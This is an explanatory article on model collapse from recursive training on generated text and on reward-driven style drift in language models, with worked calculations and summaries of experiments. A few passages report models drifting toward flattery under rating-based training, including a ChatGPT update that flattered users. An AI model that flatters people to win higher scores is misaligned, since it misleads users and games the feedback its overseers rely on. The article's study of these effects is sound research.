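# Model collapse and reward-driven style drift in language models

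## Two ways a model's output returns to its training

Model collapse is the loss of variety, and eventually of quality, in language models trained repeatedly on text from earlier models. Reward-driven style drift is a change in a model's style, for example towards flattery, emojis or a favourite word, that occurs when people or programs score its responses and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. In both processes a model's output changes the next version, through the text itself in model collapse and through judgements about the text in style drift.

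Model collapse and reward-driven style drift can look alike to a user, because either can leave a chatbot sounding much the same whatever the question. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how developers build these systems and a few ways of measuring variety.

### How developers train a language model

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In its example, after "so long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. To generate text, a program draws a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. (Real models work the same way with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives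 the probability of a whole passage, so a language model amounts to a probability distribution over text. Rare words, facts and styles each get very little of that probability, and together they make up the tail of the distribution.

Pretraining sets most of these probabilities. Developers have the model predict each next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the network's internal numbers to make the word that came next more probable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion such numbers and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how this Llama model continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a law on internet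 gambling and a 1961 convention on plant varieties.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to answer requests. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions with suitable responses and train the model to reproduce the responses word by word. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an early failure that shows why SFT is needed. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, a GPT model wrote another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. SFT is still next-word prediction, but on chosen text, so the model picks up the habits of whoever or whatever wrote the example responses as it learns to answer.

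In reinforcement learning, the model generates a response, called a rollout, and receives a score for it. Training then raises the probability of responses that scored well and lowers the probability of those that scored badly. In mathematics, a program can check the answer and supply the score. No program can check whether a condolence letter is good, so for most kinds of writing, companies use preferences instead. The model writes two responses to one prompt, and a person, or sometimes another model, picks the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and use its predictions to score rollouts that no person reads. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style and of subtle tastes that are hard to quantify.

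A preference label records only that someone judged one response better than another. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The rejected response is just "Yes." The chosen one admits ignorance, then asserts that Americans call all bottled processed foods smoothies. Neither response is right. A reward model is trained to fit the label using whatever differences exist between the two, including length and a chatty tone.

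### Text that returns, and scores that return

The first way a model's output returns to training is as text in the training data. Developers gather this data from the web, which now holds a great deal of writing that models produced or helped to produce. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen to later GPT models once earlier ones had written much of the text online. In a post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, they pointed to the writing assistants in ordinary editing tools, which can add a model's phrasing to a person's own article and so to the web, even if nobody posts raw chatbot output. Developers also train on generated text deliberately. Xie and Hu (2026) note in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that the supply of available training data is shrinking and that generated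 text is a way to extend it.

Xie and Hu describe the loop as a mixture in which a share λ of each round's training data comes from the current model and the remaining 1 − λ comes from people. At λ = 0.3, three documents in ten are generated, and at λ = 1 all of them are. A model's output is a finite sample of what it could have produced, so it misses some rare things by chance, and the next model starts from a slightly thinner tail. This random change is called sampling drift, and it can begin without anyone's taste or intention.

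The second way a model's output returns to its training is through scores. A user presses a thumbs-up button, a paid annotator picks one of two responses, or a reward model assigns a number, and training then makes similar output more or less likely depending on the score. Nobody needs to publish or scrape the output. The result is reward-driven drift, in which the model moves toward whatever the scores favor. A well-known case is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT flatter its users.

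Suppose a model opens half its replies with "Sure" and half with "Great question". If a hundred of its replies become the next model's training data, the split might shift to 54 to 46. The following round starts from that split and may move it in either direction. Over enough rounds, one opening is likely to take over, and because they started even, which one does is a matter of chance. Suppose instead that raters pick "Great question" slightly more often than "Sure". The updates then tend to favor "Great question", and they would tend to do so again if someone repeated the whole process from the start.

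The division between random change from text and directed change from scores is not strict, because people choose which generated text to keep. A writer who asks a model for five drafts and publishes the liveliest has put a preference into text that later models may train on. Such selection, by people or by a program, is called curation, and it can matter a good deal. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, trained image models on the output of earlier ones. When they sampled without favouring better-looking images, quality and diversity both fell. When they favoured those images, quality held up but diversity fell faster.

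The central questions are when a model's output narrows at random, when something pushes it in a particular direction, and how to tell the difference given only the output and perhaps some knowledge of the training. The answers affect the choice of remedy. Adding human text may restore the tail of the distribution lost through sampling, but adding it elsewhere in training won't stop a reward model from giving flattery high scores.

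### Entropy, perplexity and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so it falls when a model's output narrows. In bits, it is −Σ p log₂ p, which is the average surprise of a single draw. The four next-word probabilities above (.44, .33, .15 and .08) have an entropy of 1.75 bits. Four equal probabilities would have 2 bits, and a single word with probability 1 would have 0.

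Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a particular text. It is 2 raised to the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that gives each of those words a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely words. Shumailov and colleagues report that OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, had a mean perplexity of 115 on a collection of Wikipedia text before they fine-tuned it on that collection, and 34 afterwards.

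A lower figure is better when people wrote the text. On generated text, a low figure means only that the text was predictable, so a page of clichés would also score low.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions, P and Q. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* gives it as the sum, over all outcomes, of P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as P assigns more probability to outcomes that are unlikely under Q. If the model that uses its two openings equally has a successor that uses them 90% and 10% of the time, the successor's divergence from the original is 0.53 bits. The original's divergence from the successor is 0.74 bits, so the order matters.

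The order of the two distributions matters most in the tail. If people still use a word to which the model gives zero probability, the divergence is infinite when human text comes first, but that word's own term in the sum is zero when the model comes first.

Developers also use KL divergence during RLHF to limit how far the model drifts from a reference model, a saved copy that stays fixed during training. Lambert's *Lecture 10* summarises the reinforcement learning step as maximising the reward minus a penalty for this drift. The reward determines the direction in which the model changes.

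None of these measures shows by itself which words became more common, so that has to be checked as well. A successor that says "Sure" 90% of the time and one that says "Great question" 90% of the time have the same entropy, 0.47 bits, and the same divergence from the original, which used both equally often. If a model went from 90% "Sure" to 90% "Great question", its entropy would stay the same, and only the KL divergence, at 2.5 bits, would show the change.

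### Model collapse and mode collapse

Shumailov and his co-authors introduced the term model collapse in a May 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*. *Nature* published a later version in July 2024. According to their Light Blue Touchpaper post, they first called the effect "model dementia" but changed the name after a colleague whose father had suffered from dementia objected. The *Nature* paper distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, a model begins to lose information about the tail of the data distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variance. Early collapse is harder to notice because a model can lose many rare things while its ordinary answers stay as good as before.

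Alemohammad and his co-authors studied the same loop in image models, in a preprint that went online on July 4, 2023, about five weeks after *The Curse of Recursion*. They called such loops "self-consuming" and named the resulting condition Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease. They concluded that without enough fresh real data in each round, either the quality or the diversity of the images would keep falling.

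Researchers have used the term "model collapse" inconsistently ever since. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions, some of which contradict one another. Under one definition, any worsening on real data counts as collapse, while under another only worsening without limit does. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, an error score for generated faces doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They counted that as collapse, but a team led by Matthias Gerstgrasser looked at the same graph and did not. For language, the definitions most relevant to variety are the disappearance of the distribution's tail and the shrinking of its overall variance.

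Schaeffer and colleagues list among the eight the disappearance of whole modes, which are peaks in the distribution, or common types of output. People sometimes call this mode collapse, an older term that comes from generative adversarial networks, a 2014 design for image models. One network generates images while a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. If the second network reliably classifies a handful of generated images as real, the first may end up producing little else. A generator of handwritten digits, for example, might draw only 1s and 7s. This can happen in a single training run, without a later model being trained on the output. Researchers have since applied the term to chatbots whose answers became alike after fine-tuning or RLHF.

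Mode collapse describes the state of a model, while model collapse describes how a series of models came to lose variety. RLHF can cause mode collapse without any recycling of generated text. In early model collapse, a series of models can lose rare words over several rounds while keeping every common type of output. People confuse the two terms, and they also apply "model collapse" to other changes. When ChatGPT began to mention goblins unusually often in the spring of 2026, some commentators called that model collapse, although a rare word becoming common is close to the opposite of rare words disappearing.

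## How repeated sampling and retraining removes rare text

The simplest language model that can lose a rare word is a table of word frequencies. To train it, a program counts each word in a text of M words and divides by M. To generate text, the program draws M words at random using the probabilities in the table, then counts them to make the next table. Under replacement, the program trains each new table only on the output of the previous one. The table ignores word order, so its output is unreadable, but sampling is its only source of error, which makes the loss of rare words easy to calculate.

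### The chance of missing a word

If a word has frequency p, one draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and M independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^M. For small p, this is very close to e^(−Mp), so it depends almost entirely on Mp, the expected number of times the word appears.

A word with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 appears once on average in a sample of 100,000 words, but there is about a 37% chance that it doesn't appear at all. In a sample of 1,000,000 words, it appears ten times on average, and the chance of missing it falls roughly 8,000-fold, to about 0.005%. The larger sample can still miss rarer words, and a word with a frequency of 1 in 1,000,000 has the same 37% chance of being absent from it.

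Once a word is missing from the output, the next table gives it a probability of zero and no later round can produce it. If a thousand words each have a frequency of 1 in 100,000 and each round generates 100,000 words, about 630 are left after one round, 470 after two and 160 after ten. The losses slow because the remaining words have, on average, become more common.

### Drift without a direction

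In the Wright-Fisher model from population genetics, each generation inherits a random sample of the previous generation's genes, and rare variants die out by chance even when they do no harm. Riis (2026) proved in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that a word-frequency model retrained under full replacement follows exactly this process, with words in place of gene variants and the corpus in place of the gene pool.

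Riis's Theorem 1 also covers partial replacement. Let m be a word's current frequency and a the share of the corpus that each round replaces, using a fresh batch of M generated words. The word's expected frequency in the next round is still m, with variance a²m(1 − m)/M.

Rare words keep disappearing even though their expected frequency stays the same. In the example above, 370 of the thousand words are lost in the first round, and the remaining 630 now occur about 1.6 times each, so the average over all thousand is still one occurrence. Each word's frequency changes at random from round to round, with no downward bias, but under full replacement a frequency that reaches zero stays at zero.

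The variance formula shows why rare words are affected most. With full replacement and M = 100,000, the frequency of a word that makes up 1% of the text typically changes by about 3% of its value in a round. For a word with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, the typical change is as large as the frequency itself.

Replacing less of the corpus slows the drift. At a = 0.5 the formula gives a quarter of the full-replacement variance, and a word that the fresh batch misses still keeps half its old frequency. In an appendix, Riis analyzes a stricter version in which each round overwrites a random share a of the corpus's M positions. The fresh batch is then smaller and chance also decides which old words remain, so the variance is about a(2 − a)m(1 − m)/M, or three quarters of the full-replacement figure at a = 0.5. Whatever the value of a, a word that fills k of the M positions eventually either disappears,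 with probability 1 − k/M, or takes over the whole corpus. Partial replacement only delays this outcome, because later rounds can overwrite whatever this round kept. A permanent stock of human text, however, can put lost words back.

### Phrases go before words

Retraining can remove more from a model that uses context. Riis fitted a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. The corpus has about four million words, with some 55,000 distinct ones. To continue "Sherlock Holmes", the model draws from all the words that follow that pair in the corpus. If the pair never occurs, the model uses the words that follow "Holmes" alone, and if there are none, it uses overall word frequencies, a procedure called back-off.

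A phrase can't be more common than its rarest word and is usually much rarer, so sampling tends to remove the phrase before any of its words. Once a two-word context is gone from the corpus, the model backs off to the second word alone and samples from everything that follows it anywhere. This favors continuations common to many phrases over those specific to one. The next round trains on that more generic text, which gives common continuations a further advantage. Because back-off still produces a continuation, the output doesn't show that a phrase is missing.

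After 12 rounds of full replacement, 47.3% of Conan Doyle's distinct words were left, but only 21.1% of the distinct three-word sequences. Riis got similar results with Jane Austen (44.9% and 16.9%) and Charles Darwin (40.8% and 16.5%). When each round replaced only a quarter of the Conan Doyle corpus, 86.0% of the words and 71.7% of the sequences remained.

Sampling removes forms because they are rare, whether they are correct words or mistakes not worth keeping. In a small trial, Riis inserted rare misspellings into Austen's text and ran the same loop. The standard spellings became more common and many of the misspellings disappeared, along with uncommon words that Austen had spelled correctly.

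Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, checked how much of a trigram model's loss of rarer words comes from sampling alone. Le trained series of such models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and on *Moby-Dick*, with 30,000 words and punctuation marks in each round, and tracked every word outside the 1,000 most frequent. With no human text after the start, 20% of these words were left after 12 rounds for Darwin and 18% for Melville. A drift calculation based only on the word counts, with nothing fitted to the results, was never off by more than about three percentage points, so sampling accounts for nearly all the missing words in a model this simple. The text had also become garbled by the twelfth round, when one sample from the Darwin series read "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept."

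### The same loss in a bell curve

Variety can also mean the spread of a quantity, such as sentence length. Suppose a model represents sentence lengths by a Gaussian, or bell curve, with variance σ². Each round draws n lengths from the curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable.

The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the n points from their own mean. Because the sample mean minimizes this average, its expected value is (1 − 1/n)σ², less than the σ² expected when distances are measured from the true mean. With n = 100, the variance shrinks by 1% per round on average, so about half is left after 69 rounds and 37% after 100.

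Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant from round to round. Shumailov and his co-authors proved that even with this correction, the variance goes to zero with probability 1, because each round multiplies it by a random factor whose average is 1. If the factor were 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, one round of each would leave 0.75 of the original variance, and almost all long runs would shrink it further. The expected variance stays constant only because a few possible runs produce very large values. The mean also drifts randomly before it settles, so the last models in the series would produce sentences of nearly identical length, possibly different from the original average.

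### How many rounds it takes

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) calculates how quickly these losses happen under full replacement. A word that occurs c times in the original text has at least a 1 − e^(−c/k) chance of still being present after k rounds. A word that occurs ten times has at least a 63% chance of surviving ten rounds and at least a 9.5% chance of surviving a hundred. A word that occurs a thousand times has a better than 99.99% chance of surviving a hundred. The number of rounds it takes to lose a word is therefore roughly proportional to how often it occurred at the start. In the Gaussian case, the number of rounds before the spread collapses grows in proportion to n.

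The formula for words treats each word in isolation. Suresh and his co-authors tested a fuller version on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, generating a million tokens per round. It also worked well for models that use longer contexts. They concluded that collapse could be very slow in practice if the training samples are large and the models fit them nearly optimally.

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a single context, such as "once upon a", and the n words that follow it in each round, one after each occurrence. In effect, it measures variety by the chance that two of the model's continuations differ. Under full replacement, this chance is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each round, as the Gaussian's variance is. For the chatbot that starts out using "Sure" and "Great question" equally often, with a hundred replies a round,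 the chance that two replies open differently falls on average from 50% to about 25% after 69 rounds.

Eventually only one continuation is left. Seddik and his co-authors proved that the expected number of rounds this takes is between the order of n and the order of n², and their simulations suggest that it is close to n. The probability that a given continuation is the one left equals its original probability. If "Sure" began at 90% and "Great question" at 10%, "Sure" would be the one left in nine out of ten repetitions of the whole process, and "Great question" in the tenth.

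Seddik and his co-authors expect total collapse to come fairly quickly in a given context, whereas Suresh and his co-authors stress how slow collapse is. Both are right for the sample sizes they consider. A corpus can contain billions of words but only a handful of examples of what follows a particular phrase. If a context appears ten times in each round, the variety of text that follows it falls by about half in seven rounds, however large the rest of the corpus is. Adding more text therefore protects common words very well but helps unusual phrases much less.

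### Errors that a larger sample does not remove

A word-frequency table can represent any set of frequencies and fits its data exactly, but neural networks do neither. Shumailov and colleagues therefore list two sources of error in addition to sampling error. They call sampling error "statistical approximation error", and it disappears as the sample size approaches infinity.

Functional expressivity error comes from a model's limited capacity. If sentence lengths cluster around 8 words and around 30, a single Gaussian can't represent both clusters, no matter how much data it is fitted to, and will put substantial probability on the lengths in between, which are rare. A neural network can likewise give some probability to text that never occurs, or almost none to text that does. If this were the only error, it would distort the distribution only in the first round, because later models of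 the same kind could copy the distorted distribution perfectly.

Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the network in small steps and introduces biases, as does the choice of what to optimise. These biases would remain even with unlimited data and a network of unlimited capacity.

When a model is trained on exact samples of its own output, the expected change is zero, as Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) show in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. Training on a response raises that response's probability and lowers others, but these changes cancel on average because the probabilities always add up to 1. Finite samples still add noise, but in no particular direction.

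Common training settings upset this balance. Sumit and his co-authors had Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on its own answers and repeated the process for five rounds. The entropy of the model's output fell by 60% between the first set of answers and the fifth. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test fell only from 57.3% to 56.7% after five rounds, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

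They traced the fall in entropy to two settings. The program went over each answer twice in training, and by the second pass the model had already moved towards that answer, so the pushes no longer cancelled. The program also generated the answers with top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, here 95%. With both settings, the model kept about 80% of its entropy from one round to the next. Turning off top-p sampling alone raised this to 86%, and making a single pass alone raised it to 94%. With both changes, the entropy stayed flat. That last result comes from a single run, but it is the result expected if the pushes cancel.

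Top-p sampling also reinforces itself. At the start, the most likely token had at least 95% of the probability in 73% of the model's steps, so the program always chose it in those steps. After five rounds, this happened in 90% of steps.

### Lower temperature makes common outputs more common

Like top-p sampling, temperature can sharpen a model's output. It is a setting that makes the draw more or less random. For a temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. Below 1, probability moves from the tail to the outputs that were already likely. Developers often choose a value below 1 because the text tends to read better, although *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) cites evidence that this also makes it less diverse.

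Suppose one phrasing is ten times as likely as another, each round generates text at temperature 0.9, and each new model reproduces the distribution of its training text perfectly, with no sampling noise or fitting error. The first round turns the 10-to-1 preference into 10^(1/0.9), or about 12.9 to 1. The next model learns this ratio, and sampling from it sharpens the ratio again, to about 17 to 1. The next three rounds raise it to about 24, 33 and 49 to 1. If these are the only two phrasings, the less common one falls from 9% of the text to 2% after five rounds and to about one in 740 after ten.

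This change consistently favours the more common phrasing, even though no reward was involved. With sampling alone, the less common phrasing has an expected share of 9% in every round, and it would take over completely in one repetition out of eleven. At temperature 0.9 with large samples, its share falls in every repetition. A consistent shift in a model's output therefore does not by itself show that someone's preferences caused it. Lowering the temperature can only favour the phrasing that is already more common, whereas a reward can make a rare phrasing common. If two phrasings are equally common, a lower temperature favours neither until chance gives one a lead, and then it enlarges that lead.

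In *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) proved how a model behaves in the long run when generated text is repeatedly added to its training data. At a sampling temperature of 1, the model doesn't drift systematically, apart from fitting error. Below 1, a model that fits its data closely will most likely end up producing only a few outputs. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution, and the model will likely end up producing a large set of outputs about equally often, which destroys the original distribution just as thoroughly. Any temperature other than 1 eventually has one of these effects unless enough outside data keeps arriving.

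A temperature slightly below 1 is enough to cause a large loss of diversity. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, compared ways of generating text over nine rounds of replacement, using two small models, GPT-2 and the newer SmolLM2. The models continued passages from Wikipedia, and a diversity score measured how rarely each continuation repeated its own phrases. Human text scored 88.8. At temperature 0.9, the score fell from 87.8 to 25.1 for GPT-2 and from 83.0 to 24.4 for SmolLM2.

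With plain sampling at temperature 1, the diversity scores didn't fall. GPT-2's score rose to 99.8, well above the human figure, which means its text hardly repeated itself. But its similarity to human text dropped from 90 to 7 on a 100-point scale, a decline that diversity scores alone would not have shown. SmolLM2 did much better, ending with a similarity score of 84. Fitting errors seem the most likely explanation for GPT-2's decline, since plain sampling passes on misplaced probability that temperature 0.9 would have suppressed.

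For the language experiment in their *Nature* paper, Shumailov and his co-authors generated text with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Drayson and his co-authors found that beam search led to some of the fastest deterioration among the methods they tried. Part of the decline in the *Nature* experiment may therefore come from the search for probable text rather than from finite samples.

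### Where transformers depart from the arithmetic

Word-count models isolate the loss of rare text so that it can be calculated exactly. Riis doesn't claim that transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, behave the same way. Transformers differ in ways that can speed up the loss or slow it down.

A transformer gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so a word missing from one round's text can in principle come back in the next. It also generalizes across contexts, so a phrase that never appears in the training text may still get a reasonable probability if similar phrases do appear. A trigram model can't use similarities between phrases and can only back off to statistics for shorter word sequences.

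Many experiments also start every round from the same pretrained network, which has already learned from a great deal of human text. Le did this with OPT-125m, the small Meta model that Shumailov and his co-authors used, sampling at temperature 1 with no human text as a prompt. After ten rounds of replacement, the generated text still had 59% of its original rare words, while the drift calculation predicted 33%. The first copy had kept 75%, slightly below the predicted 78%, so something was supplying rare words in the later rounds.

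Le tested whether the pretrained weights help models retain rare words, using summaries of research papers written after OPT's pretraining and keeping 30% human text in every round. Le compared these models with others trained only on human text and measured their extra surprisal on human writing, in bits per word. When every round restarted from the pretrained weights, the extra surprisal levelled off at about 0.7 bits for rare words and 0.3 for common ones. When each round continued from the previous round's weights, the figure for rare words reached 1.2 bits and was still rising. Restarting from the pretrained weights therefore seems to limit the loss of rare words, but a developer who pretrained a new model from scratch on mostly generated text would not have this protection.

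Without pretraining, a transformer can lose rare words faster than sampling alone would predict. Le trained a very small character-level transformer from scratch each round, starting with Darwin's text. The first model already misspelled most rare words, and after six rounds of replacement only 4% of them were left. The misspellings were a fitting error that added to the sampling error, because they left no correct copy of those words in the sampled text for the next model to learn from.

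Seddik and his co-authors tried to separate sampling error from the error caused by limited model capacity in a transformer. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on Shakespeare and then treated that model, rather than Shakespeare, as the original source. Every later model had the same architecture and so could in principle represent the source exactly, which reduced the role of limited capacity. When the previous model's output fully replaced the training data each round, the models still moved further from the first copy. Models trained on a mixture that included the original data stayed stable. Imperfect training may have contributed, but the result fits the theory's prediction for sampling error.

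Facts are harder to count than words, because a text can express the same fact in many ways. Le invented 2,000 people, assigned each to one of 50 cities and used 16 phrasings to state where they lived, mentioning some people hundreds of times and others about once. OPT-125m models were restarted each round and trained on 30% human-style text and 70% generated text. They later gave the right city for 19% of the people, compared with 55% for models trained only on the human-style text. When 40% of the people moved between rounds, the models trained with generated text named an out-of-date city for 8% of them. A word-frequency table can show the loss of a word, but it can't represent a fact that is copied accurately after it has stopped being true.

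## Experiments that train language models on their own text

Since 2023, researchers have run this loop on transformers mostly by fine-tuning a small pretrained model on its own output, because pretraining a new model for every round would take far more compute. Their results differ more than calculations about rare words would suggest. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the model generates its text, how much human text stays in the training data, and which kind of loss the researchers measure.

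### Rising perplexity in OPT-125m

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They split the collection into 64-token blocks and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, using a five-way beam search. The continuations formed a new dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next model, and they ran this process for nine rounds. The prompts always came from the original human-written text, so a model that made no errors would have reproduced WikiText-2 exactly.

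The first model had a perplexity of 34 on human-written test passages. Later models trained without any of the original human-written data scored 20 to 28 points worse. Later models that trained on a random tenth of the original data in every round did only slightly worse than the first. Those models also trained for ten epochs (passes over the data) instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

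*Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) reanalyzes numbers read off the published graphs and finds that perplexity jumps in the first round and then levels off. Sampling error that builds up slowly would produce a steadier rise. The jump looks more like the effect of a single switch from human prose to prose generated by beam search, which is far more predictable.

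Given a passage about who designed medieval church towers, the first model wrote about Revival architecture, the model from round five listed languages, and the model from round nine listed black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits. The first model assigned increasingly high probability to text from later rounds, but that text also included sequences the first model would almost never have produced. The models were losing variety while adding errors. A strong penalty on repeated words didn't help, and it doubled the perplexity.

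### Variety of words, sentence structure and meaning

Perplexity doesn't show which kind of variety a model has lost. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured three kinds in OPT-350m, a larger model from the same family. They trained six models, each from a fresh copy of the pretrained model. The first was trained on human text, and each later one only on its predecessor's output. They did this for three tasks: summarising news articles, completing the abstracts of computational linguistics papers and writing stories.

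Lexical diversity is variety in wording. The simplest measure, the type-token ratio, divides the number of different words by the total number of words, so "the cat saw the dog" scores 4/5. Distinct-n does the same for sequences of n words. Both scores fall as a text gets longer, so only texts of equal length are comparable. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences each generated sentence shares with the others. Guo et al. subtracted it from 1 so that a higher score means more variety.

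To measure semantic diversity, or variety in meaning, they used a separate model that turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score is the cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point the same way, averaged over pairs of vectors. To measure syntactic diversity, they used a parser to build a tree for each sentence showing which word depends on which, and the score is the average distance between trees. A text whose sentences all follow one pattern scores low even if its vocabulary is large.

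Diversity fell from round to round, and semantic diversity fell least. The decline was largest in story writing, the task with the fewest constraints, plausibly because a story prompt leaves much more of the content to the model than a news article does. News summaries averaged 28 tokens and their source articles averaged 386, so human text determined most of what a summary could contain.

### Which structures disappear

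Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, counted 17 features in the output of five models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Pythia-2.8B. These counts can show which constructions have disappeared, which an average distance between syntax trees can't. In each of ten rounds, a model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then continued training on them, with no human text mixed in. Liu sampled at a temperature of 0.9, with top-p of 0.95, top-k of 50 and a mild repetition penalty.

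Liu gave each feature a depth from 0 to 3, according to how many nested grammatical relations it requires. A writer can drop "however" into almost any sentence, so its depth is 0. A passive or a question changes how the clause is built, so its depth is 2. In GPT-2, the rates changed as follows:

| Feature | Depth | Change after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Connectives such as "however" and "moreover" | 0 | +126% |
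| Hedges such as "perhaps" | 0 | +44% |
| Em-dashes | 0 | +29% |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | −99% |
| Regular past tense | 1 | +80% |
| Semicolons | 1 | −64% |
| Question marks | 2 | −92% |
| Passives | 2 | −56% |
| Relative clauses | 2 | −28% |
| Subjunctives | 3 | −53% |

Averaged over all 17 features, the change was +25% at depth 0, −10% at depth 1, −47% at depth 2 and −53% at depth 3. Common measures of complexity rose even though the text contained fewer questions, passives and relative clauses. The average depth of a sentence's syntax tree increased from 3.8 to 5.6, and words got longer.

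Across the five models, a feature's rate of decline had a rank correlation of 0.54 with its depth and 0.23 with its frequency, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When Liu fine-tuned GPT-2 on fresh human text instead, the correlation with depth was 0.04, so continued training alone doesn't produce the pattern.

Liu presents this as evidence against the idea that features disappear because they are rare. It doesn't conflict with the arithmetic of sampling drift, which applies to individual words and phrases. At GPT-2's starting rate, 3,000 texts contain roughly 4,000 passives, and chance would change a count that large by only a percent or two per round. A fall of 56% in ten rounds therefore requires a consistent bias in how the model generates text or learns from it.

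Results from the larger models don't support the claim in the paper's subtitle that "deep syntax dies". In Pythia-2.8B, clause structure hardly declined. Features at depth 2 fell by an average of 3% and subjunctives rose by 4%, while surface markers, at depth 0, rose by 345%. In Pythia-1.4B, question marks became 44% more common. The evidence from GPT-2 alone is also weak. Its correlation of 0.37 was not statistically significant, and three shorter runs with different random seeds gave correlations between 0.09 and 0.18. All 32 prompts were openings of statements, which probably steered the models towards essays and away from questions and exclamations. However, the pooled correlation rose slightly when Liu left those two features out.

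The growth of surface markers depended on the decoding settings. When Liu used plain sampling at temperature 1 for five rounds, the use of "however" and "moreover" no longer surged. Clause structures still declined faster than simpler features, with features at depth 2 falling by 26.5% and those at depths 0 and 1 by about 11%.

### Why measures of vocabulary disagree

In Liu's GPT-2 run, the type-token ratio within 100-word stretches rose from 89% to 98%, whereas Guo and his co-authors found that lexical diversity fell. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own output for nine rounds, starting from English literature, and found both changes in the same text. At temperature 1, the model repeated words less within 100-word stretches, where the ratio rose from 75% to 84%, but it used a smaller vocabulary overall, with 43% fewer different words in texts of equal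 length.

Srivastava distinguishes how many different words a text uses (its richness) from how evenly it uses them. One measure sensitive to evenness is min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the most common word's share of the text. If that share falls from one word in 16 to one in 32, min-entropy rises from 4 bits to 5, no matter how many rare words have disappeared.

Srivastava generated the training text at a range of temperatures but measured every model with the same settings. Richness and min-entropy both fell after training on text generated at 0.70, and both rose after training on text generated at 1.25. Between about 0.93 and 1.04, richness fell while min-entropy rose. Researchers working near temperature 1 can therefore report a loss or a gain in diversity, depending on which measure they use. This may be why the diversity score that Drayson and his co-authors used went up for GPT-2 under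 plain sampling. A fall in richness alongside a rise in min-entropy doesn't necessarily mean the model is damaged, because fine-tuning on human text sometimes produced the same result while the model's predictions improved.

### Wrong answers in fluent text

In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied factual knowledge. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model from Google, on 8,000 Wikipedia passages per round. The previous model had generated 25%, 50% or 100% of these passages, using top-p sampling at 95% and a limit of 64 candidate tokens. Each round of training lasted only half an epoch. After each round, they gave the model 100 questions in each of five subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test.

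The paper describes three stages in which the model first answers correctly, then gives well-formed wrong answers with high confidence, and finally produces incoherent output. On a question about what motivated the Spanish in the Americas, the model in the series with 25% generated text chose the right answer in round 4 with a probability of 0.945. In round 6 it chose "Escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 0.936, and it still did so in round 12. In the series with 50% generated text, the same wrong answer had appeared by round 4.

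When models were trained only on generated text, the stage of confident errors was short or absent. Scores for answer quality reached their minimum by round 5, and later output broke down into repetition and stray symbols. Fluency outlasted accuracy only in the series trained on at least half human text. The example question is weak evidence for the all-generated series, because its answer was already wrong in round 0, when all three series should have been using the same unmodified model.

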